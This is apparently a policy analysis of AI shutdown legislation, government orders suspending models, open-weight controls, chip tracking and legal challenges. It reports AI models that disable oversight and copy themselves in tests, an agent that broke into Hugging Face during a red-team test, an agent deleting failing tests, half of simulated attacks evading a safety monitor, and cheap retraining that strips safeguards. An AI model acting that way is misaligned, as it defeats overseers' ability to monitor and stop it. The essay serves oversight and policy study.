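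The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, the bill would not cover a new model with no earnings in the previous year until the following January, unless the model counts as the same technology as its predecessor. DHS could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it must do every year.

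The bill calls the events that matter "covered incidents". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

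Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad, since a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended.

A company must report an incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill does not require the company to look for incidents, so a company that monitors its models less will have less to report.

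If DHS determines that an incident has occurred, it may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. DHS verifies this and reports to Congress.

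A company that disagrees has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. If DHS does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company has 60 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the court that struck down the broadcast flag. Making companies obey first is reasonable, since an emergency shutdown that waited for an appeal would often come too late. But the bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one.

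### Does it cover the incident that prompted it?

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems this incident caused.

The bill probably would not have covered the breach, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during such a test. The breach also involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

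Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Without the exclusion, though, companies would have to report their most productive safety tests as emergencies, and might run fewer. A better version would exclude a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

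### What the fines would mean

The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 securities filing, or about $185 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day.

| | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Company at the revenue threshold |
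|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per day | $185 million | $1.4 million |
| $2 million fine | 1% of a day's revenue | About 1.5 days' revenue |
| $20 million fine | 11% of a day's revenue | About 15 days' revenue |

The larger fine may not be enough to deter the largest companies. If an order stopped products that bring in more than 11% of Anthropic's revenue, and customers stopped paying at once, the company would lose more each day by obeying than by paying the fine. But many customers would switch to another of its models, and the government could ask a court to enforce the order.

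For a company at the threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue. DHS must consider factors such as culpability and good faith when it sets a fine, but company size is not one of the listed factors. A fine set purely as a share of revenue would avoid both problems.

### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

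The Senate has a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican John Kennedy. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before anyone understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. One objection blocks such a request, so this doesn't show how the Senate would vote.

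### How a provider stops a hosted model

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a large model has no single off switch because it runs on many computers at once. To shut it down, the provider has to turn away new requests and halt the jobs already running. A chatbot's answer takes seconds, but an agent may be hours into a task. If it is moving a company's customer records to a new database, stopping it halfway leaves some records in each database, and somebody has to finish the job or undo it.

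The provider must also revoke access, including access through users' accounts and the keys that other companies' software uses to reach the model. If a cloud company also offers the model, it has to act as well.

An agent may also hold passwords for outside systems, which someone has to cancel. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs.

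Finally, services that depend on the model need a fallback, such as an earlier version, a competitor's model or human staff. The bill lists backup systems and earlier versions only as measures for DHS to consider when it writes its rules.

OpenAI has built part of a shutdown capability for its own research and described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

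This suggests that a legal requirement to have a stop control would cost a large provider little, whereas telephone carriers needed new software for thousands of switches to comply with CALEA. But the 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not ChatGPT, and excludes the time needed to move businesses to a fallback.

Monitoring a model probably takes more resources than stopping it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a "substantial safety overhead" from OpenAI's new controls, which include automated monitoring of a model's reasoning and tool use. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

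A stop control is only useful if someone notices the problem, and the published results on detection are mixed. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, by running each of 40 simulated attacks past the monitor 10 times. According to Axios, half of the attacks evaded the monitor all 10 times, and the monitor caught only eight every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

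A model that resisted shutdown would be harder to stop. Supporters of the bill cite controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The provider could still shut down a model on its own computers unless the model had tampered with the controls, but it couldn't use those controls to shut down a copy elsewhere. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

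### A shutdown without a shutdown law

The US government has already caused a worldwide shutdown of two AI models without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer.

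Anthropic went further than the order required because it could not check its users' nationality at scale, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. By late that evening, the company had asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak of Fable could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' public models could also find. No independent body decided who was right.

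The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. It is also unsettled whether using a model over a network counts as an export.

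*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The government had reversed the order by 9 July.

The June order is the best available evidence that a stop can work. Anthropic withdrew a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, apparently within hours. But it was an easy test, because the company cooperated, the models did not resist and customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

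Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act also cite the order as a reason for clear rules. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly". The bill would at least define the grounds for an order and require a report to Congress. In its statement, Anthropic likewise supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as part of a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

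But the bill might not have applied in June. It lets DHS order a shutdown only after a covered incident, and demonstrating a jailbreak may not count as one, especially if the model was following a user's instructions. The bill would add a second power with better procedures, but it wouldn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export law again.

### Is it another Clipper chip?

Some critics compare the bill to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls both backdoors, meaning deliberate weaknesses that attackers will try to exploit.

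Each Clipper chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of that key. With every call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police with a court order could collect the two halves and use them to unlock this field and recover the key to the call.

In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could forge the field, which let them keep the chip's encryption while preventing the police from decrypting their calls. The CyberScoop article wrongly describes this flaw as a way for unauthorised people to exploit the backdoor. The chip was voluntary, few people bought it, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

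Someone who stole Clipper's stored keys could have listened to calls in secret for years, whereas an intruder who seizes a stop control can switch off a service. A shutdown may do great damage, but it is obvious almost at once, and the provider can usually restore the service. The CyberScoop article concedes that Clipper threatened confidentiality and the bill threatens availability, but treats the underlying mistake as the same.

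Clipper also added a function that an encrypted telephone didn't need, whereas every provider of a hosted model already needs to be able to stop it, if only to install updates, ban abusive users and fix faults. An intruder who took over these controls today could shut the model down even if Congress had never required a shutdown capability.

The bill also doesn't give DHS its own connection to the controls. DHS would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, much as CALEA requires a carrier's employee to take part in starting a wiretap. For these reasons, "backdoor" is a poor description of what the bill requires.

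The word would fit better if governments could operate the switch themselves. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, argues that governments need a way to stop several companies' systems at once, and suggests that there could be an international switch. The group has a point about speed, since contacting each company separately could take hours or days. But a shared switch would also let an intruder, or an official acting on a false alarm, stop several companies' systems at once.

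Automatic shutdown creates a smaller version of this risk. OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and an attacker might trigger them by imitating the behaviour that the monitor detects.

Clipper's failure is still relevant because users could get around the feature and customers didn't want it. People can similarly get around the bill by running downloaded weights beyond the developer's reach, and foreign customers may not want a service that Washington can switch off. In June Henna Virkkunen, a senior European Commission official, said one aim of the EU's technology policy was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

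Virkkunen's concern predates the bill and comes from the US government's existing power over American companies. Chavez argues that no provider can exempt itself from that power by contract, so only the US government can reassure its allies, by limiting the power. The bill could help a little by setting conditions for a shutdown, but it contains no special protection for foreign customers.

### What happens to the services that depend on it?

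A shutdown could be most dangerous where people rely on the model. The CyberScoop article warns about banks, power grids and water systems that come to depend on AI agents, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports similar concerns about business continuity. An extreme form of the objection appears in the title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

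Chavez, whose main concern is cutoffs that affect allies, proposes exempting essential services such as health care, so that the AI systems they use keep running even during a full cutoff. This makes sense if the US government is restricting access for trade or security reasons, but it is much riskier if the model is malfunctioning, because it could do the most harm in a hospital or a power grid.

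A prepared fallback would be safer than an exemption. Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent test results. A shutdown is an inconvenience if the hospital has an older system ready and its staff have practised with it, but patients may wait days for a diagnosis if the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to sort the results. An earlier version of the model may not be a suitable fallback because it may have the same fault, and competitors may not have enough computers to take on all the model's users at short notice.

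The bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it doesn't require anyone to prepare or test a fallback. Under CALEA, many telephone switches had working wiretap software but no staff trained to use it, and an AI shutdown capability could have the same problem. The AI bill requires DHS to verify compliance with an emergency order after the company says it has obeyed, so DHS could discover during an emergency that nobody knows the procedure. DHS could require regular drills in its rules, but they would probably cost more than the shutdown capability itself.

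Supporters reply that reliable controls will encourage people to use AI in important services. In the statement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares these controls to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers that their competitors can't.

This is plausible, and Salesforce is already selling such controls. But if customers want them, many companies will supply them without a law, as phone makers did with anti-theft locks. A mandate matters more if a company can stop its model but doesn't want to, perhaps because it would lose revenue or fall behind a competitor. The power to order a shutdown is meant for that situation.

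### Who could misuse it?

An intruder or a disgruntled employee could use a stop control for sabotage or blackmail. A provider can also cut off customers for its own reasons. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from the US government. These risks already exist, and the bill would increase them only if companies made their controls easier to access in order to comply.

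The bill would add to the government's power, and there is some evidence that an administration might abuse it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. After the June order, some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic again. The order has not been published, so that suspicion is unproven, and the jailbreak may have been a genuine concern.

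Several parts of the bill would make abuse easier. The head of DHS, whom the president appoints, decides whether an incident has occurred, and no independent technical body has to agree. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is so broad that officials could probably find one at any large provider. A mistaken or malicious order could also do a lot of damage before DHS answers a request to reconsider. Five days without any sales would cost Anthropic up to about $920 million at its third-quarter rate.

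The power to suspend individual accounts has received less attention. After a covered incident, an order could include suspending a user whom DHS identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the provider's terms of service. The bill requires proportionate action, which should rule out an order against a critic who had nothing to do with the incident, but it gives only the company, not the user, the right to ask for reconsideration.

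The government could also use the power as a threat, much as US officials reportedly quietly pressured printer manufacturers to add tracking dots. An AI company that fears a shutdown order might agree to a private request that no court will review.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would trigger it but only loosely defines what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Chavez proposes that the government choose the narrowest restriction that addresses the concern and use a full cutoff only as a last resort.

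Congress could also require DHS to publish its reasons, with any dangerous technical details removed. It could make each order expire after two weeks unless a court renews it, which would still let DHS act immediately in an emergency.

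## What happens to a requirement when anyone can run the model?

A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Anyone who downloads them can edit the surrounding code, retrain the model on new examples or run it offline.

Altered copies also spread. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that its users increasingly publish their own versions of existing models. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

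### Marks, logs and shutdown on somebody else's computer

Marking is the easiest of the three capabilities to lose, because a person who runs the weights can usually leave out the program that adds the mark. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, could remove its watermark by deleting one line of code.

Whether logs are kept depends on who operates the system. An employer that builds a recruitment tool from downloaded weights is still subject to the EU's logging duty, and regulators can find and inspect that employer. A criminal group has no reason to keep a log. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 hacking campaign because the hackers' requests passed through its own servers. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, the only records would have been on computers they controlled.

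A shutdown reaches only the copies that someone can be ordered to stop. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models within hours in June 2026 because it and its cloud partners ran them. The developer of an open-weight model could remove the download and close its hosted service, and cloud companies could stop offering the model, but copies on private machines would keep running.

### Can engineers put the feature in the weights?

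One answer is to train the feature into the model, which leaves no separate program to delete. For a text watermark, engineers can train a model on watermarked text until it favours the same words by itself. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues tested such marks and found that they did not reliably survive common changes to a model, including further training, merging two models and rounding the weights to save memory. People make these changes for innocent reasons, so a mark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

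Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests have a similar weakness. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that this could be done in minutes with a few dozen examples, and that techniques to prevent it were still inadequate.

Gomes points out that Qi's experiment also worked on a hosted model, through the retraining service that OpenAI sold to customers. Keeping weights private therefore does not remove the risk. But a hosted provider can inspect the training examples, test the retrained model and close the account, whereas nobody can do these things when someone retrains a model at home.

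The most encouraging result comes from leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times more than earlier safeguards withstood. The filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool added it to the prompt.

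Filtering training data is unlikely to make watermarks hard to remove. An attacker can undo the filtering only by finding the missing knowledge and training the model on it, but a watermark is just a learned tendency, and training on ordinary unmarked text may be enough to weaken it. Filtering is also less suitable for limiting hacking capabilities than biological ones, because a model trained without any material on software flaws would be a poor programmer.

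### What does a user give up by switching?

A user who avoids a required feature by switching to an open-weight model usually gets a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

A model from a few months ago is good enough to write an essay, a fake product review or a scam email, so users lose almost no quality by switching to an open-weight model. The gap between hosted and open-weight models matters more for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as a difficult cyberattack, but it only delays the problem. If a safeguard exists only on hosted models, defenders have roughly the length of that gap to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same task.

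The gap is wider for people who use their own computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. The user would need 16 of these cards just to hold the weights, so they would probably rent a server or settle for a smaller model.

But running costs are falling quickly. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024.

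### How legislators treat published weights

The EU's AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from other rules, but not from the marking rule. That rule applies to providers of AI systems, and weights alone are a model, not a system. A company that publishes only the weights may have no marking duty, but a company that builds an image app on them does. If a signatory of the Code of Practice publishes its weights, the Code's ban on stripping metadata becomes a licence term that a downloader can ignore with little risk of discovery.

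People who alter a model may also escape the EU's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, because under the European Commission's guidelines they take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes argues that this test misses the most dangerous changes, because removing safeguards takes very little computing power.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model over a network, so it could apply to a cloud company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model. But each company must reach the bill's $500 million revenue threshold on its own. If ten companies each earned $100 million from the same model, none would have to maintain a shutdown capability, even though the model brought in $1 billion in total.

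The bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives also exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. When DHS updates the definitions each year, it must consider how companies make their weights available. DHS might use an update to extend the duty to companies that publish weights. But no publisher can shut down downloaded copies, so in practice the extension would ban companies from publishing the weights of the largest commercial models.

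A model that escaped from its developer would cause the same problem. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which it would need to copy itself elsewhere. DHS could order the company to stop the original, but the order would not stop a copy on an unknown computer.

### Moving the requirement to the chip

Gomes thinks restricting open weights is the wrong response. The paper cites research that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those have no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. For many countries, downloaded models are the main way to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes expects restrictions to push users towards unsupervised, informal channels, and proposes putting the controls in the chips instead.

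Chips are attractive to regulators because, unlike models, they cannot be copied, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule on them could leave nearly all other electronics alone.

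Location verification is the most developed proposal. One version measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after a round trip of 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A fast answer is therefore good proof that the chip is near an approved site, unless someone has extracted its key and put it in another device.

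The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not always enough to tell one side of a border from the other.

### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. It aims to stop smuggling to China. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

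The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a later, more flexible draft with three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or location signals from the chip. Only the signals would be a mandated design feature, because a company could arrange inspections or sign statements without changing its product.

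The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $12 million in federal spending between 2026 and 2031. By comparison, software licences for CALEA cost the federal government about $450 million.

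Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version of the defence bill would include the measure. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to add the measure, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

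The bill would do little to stop people from evading requirements by using open-weight models. A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is running, so a chip in an approved data centre would pass even if it ran a model with no watermark, log or safeguards.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, has opposed built-in remote controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It points out that the chips run in hospital scanners, process air-traffic radar and help drive cars. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* explains that the company was under pressure from some American politicians, who wanted tracking devices in its chips, and from China's internet regulator, which had summoned it to explain whether its H20 chip already contained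 a backdoor.

NVIDIA had a commercial reason to deny this, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that the US government could switch off. But the security argument against remote disabling is sound. The Athens intruders used call-copying code that Ericsson had already put in the switches, and a disabling function in every chip could similarly give an attacker control over many unrelated services. Limiting the function to data-centre chips would protect most scanners and cars, but not a hospital that relies on a cloud service.

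The argument is weaker against location checks, because an intruder cannot turn off a chip just by learning where it is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when reporters asked about it.

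NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is roughly the number a leading developer might use to train a single model. NVIDIA has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

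As with phone locks, NVIDIA is introducing tracking software voluntarily while legislators prepare to require it. Phone owners wanted the lock, but a smuggler won't install tracking software. NVIDIA can refuse to sell to customers who don't report, but it has less power over chips that have already changed hands.

### Could a chip refuse to run?

Offline licensing would go further than location checks. The chip would work only with a valid licence, a short digitally signed message that permits a certain amount of computing. Once the owner had used that amount, the chip would stop until it received a new licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this for cases where the risks justify it or the owner is less trusted. They list tampering, privacy, cost and deployment time among the unsolved problems.

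This design is safer than a remote off switch because the chip needs no permanent connection to the licensing authority, so an intruder couldn't stop every chip at once by sending a command. But chips would run out of allowance if an attack disabled the authority for long enough, and anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 hardware controls. Offline licensing needs a chip that counts its own computing, which still requires research and has no working prototype. The added circuitry looks small. One proposal would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would equal at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100.

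Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If development started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, older chips would keep working without the feature, as old television tuners would have done under the broadcast flag. Ansari also warns that more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites could weaken controls based on computing power.

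Even a perfect meter couldn't enforce a watermark, because it measures the number of operations, not their output. To enforce one, the chip would have to reject any software an authority hadn't approved, as a games console rejects unlicensed games. That might keep watermarks in place, but researchers and companies would then need approval to run their own programs on their own machines.

### What cloud companies can do

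Cloud companies could act sooner. They already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power they use, and Ansari says they could use these records for monitoring today. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those customers weren't trying to hide what they were doing, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who are.

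Ansari rates identity checks on large customers as achievable in the near term. The main weakness of these checks is that a customer can split the work among several providers or countries. They would also miss someone retraining a model to remove its safeguards, because that needs so little computing that it would fall below any threshold meant for large projects.

Cloud controls work better for shutting models down than for enforcing watermarks. If investigators learn that a customer is using an open-weight model for an attack, the cloud company can close the account within minutes. The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home, so closing accounts can stop some of the most capable copies. But the company would have to read its customers' output to check for missing watermarks, and many businesses would refuse to allow that.

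### When is one unmarked model enough?

One non-compliant receiver could have defeated the broadcast flag, because its owner could upload a programme once and everybody else could download it. Open weights make a similar failure possible for AI, but the damage depends on how many people must evade the rule before serious harm occurs.

| Harm | Is one model without the feature enough? | What a rule for hosted models can still do |
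|---|---|---|
| Students submitting AI essays | No, each student has to switch models | Catch students who don't bother |
| Biased recruitment | No, each employer makes its own decisions | Provide evidence, if employers with downloaded models must also keep logs |
| Fake product reviews | Largely, since one operator can write thousands | Catch casual cheats |
| Cloned voices in telephone scams | Yes, for an organised gang | Very little, since victims rarely have a detector |
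| A faked video before an election | Yes, one video can reach millions | Help publishers prove that their own footage is genuine |
| Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Delay attackers until open-weight models catch up |

Essays and recruitment differ from the broadcast flag because each person has to evade the requirement themselves. The election video is the closest match to the flag, since a single copy can do most of the damage. The comparison is less exact for weapons, where the danger is that one determined group has a capable model. A watermark would not help there, and a shutdown order would not reach the group's copy. The developer can best reduce that risk before it publishes the weights, by testing what the model can do after retraining and by leaving the most dangerous material out of its training data.

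## Would the courts uphold such requirements?

American courts would probably uphold a marking, logging or shutdown requirement if a legislature wrote it clearly and limited it to facts or technical functions. They would be more likely to strike down a rule that an agency based on an old statute, or one that made a company express an opinion.

### Does the agency have the power?

In 2005 the D.C. Circuit struck down the broadcast flag because no statute gave the FCC power over what a television does with a programme after receiving it. A year later, the same court voted two to one to let the FCC extend CALEA to broadband and internet telephony. This time the FCC could rely on CALEA itself, which lets the agency cover services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service if it finds this to be in the public interest.

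The universities and other groups that sued had a good counter-argument. CALEA exempts "information services", and the FCC had already classified broadband as one under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term in almost the same words. The FCC answered that broadband is a hybrid, and that CALEA applies to the part that carries data but not to functions such as storing email or hosting websites.

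In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, Sentelle (2006) accepted the FCC's reading of CALEA under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. The doctrine required judges to follow a statute where it was clear and, where it was ambiguous, to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they preferred another. Sentelle noted that CALEA exempts a company only "insofar as" it provides information services, which suggests that the law can cover part of a service. He found the FCC's reading reasonable without deciding whether it was the best one.

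Judge Harry Edwards, who had written the broadcast flag ruling, dissented and called the FCC's argument "utter gobbledygook". CALEA defines information services as ones that companies offer "via telecommunications", so if the law covers the telecommunications part of every such service, the exemption for information services protects nothing. Edwards would have let the FCC cover internet telephony, but thought it needed a new statute to cover broadband. CALEA's main sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, agreed that the ruling went too far. Yost reported for the Associated Press that Leahy objected to stretching a 1994 telephone law to cover "the Internet of 2006".

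The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they can't defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. Congress can still give an agency discretion, in which case the court decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

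Under this approach, the FCC would keep part of its advantage in the broadband case. Congress had expressly asked it to decide whether a service replaces local telephone service, so judges would still respect its finding on that question. But they would interpret the information services exemption themselves, and might well prefer Edwards's reading.

CALEA's coverage of broadband is probably still safe, because *Loper Bright* also protects earlier rulings that specific agency actions were lawful. A ruling's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn it. Nash (2025) sees "serious questions" about this protection, and *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) also treats it as unresolved. The protection probably wouldn't help the FCC extend CALEA to calls with an AI assistant, since that would be a new action.

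Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. The strength of a challenge on this ground to an AI requirement therefore depends on who wrote the requirement. The challenge has little force against California's marking duties, because the legislature put them in a statute. It also looks weak against the core of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would expressly tell DHS to write shutdown rules. DHS would be more open to challenge if it used its power to update definitions to cover companies that only publish weights.

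The challenge would be strong against an AI rule based only on the FCC's general powers. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and a model's training and design have even less to do with transmission than the television receivers did. In December 2025 President Trump told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

### When does a disclosure rule compel speech?

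The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a company publish information about its product therefore regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
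- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It applies to required commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". These must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

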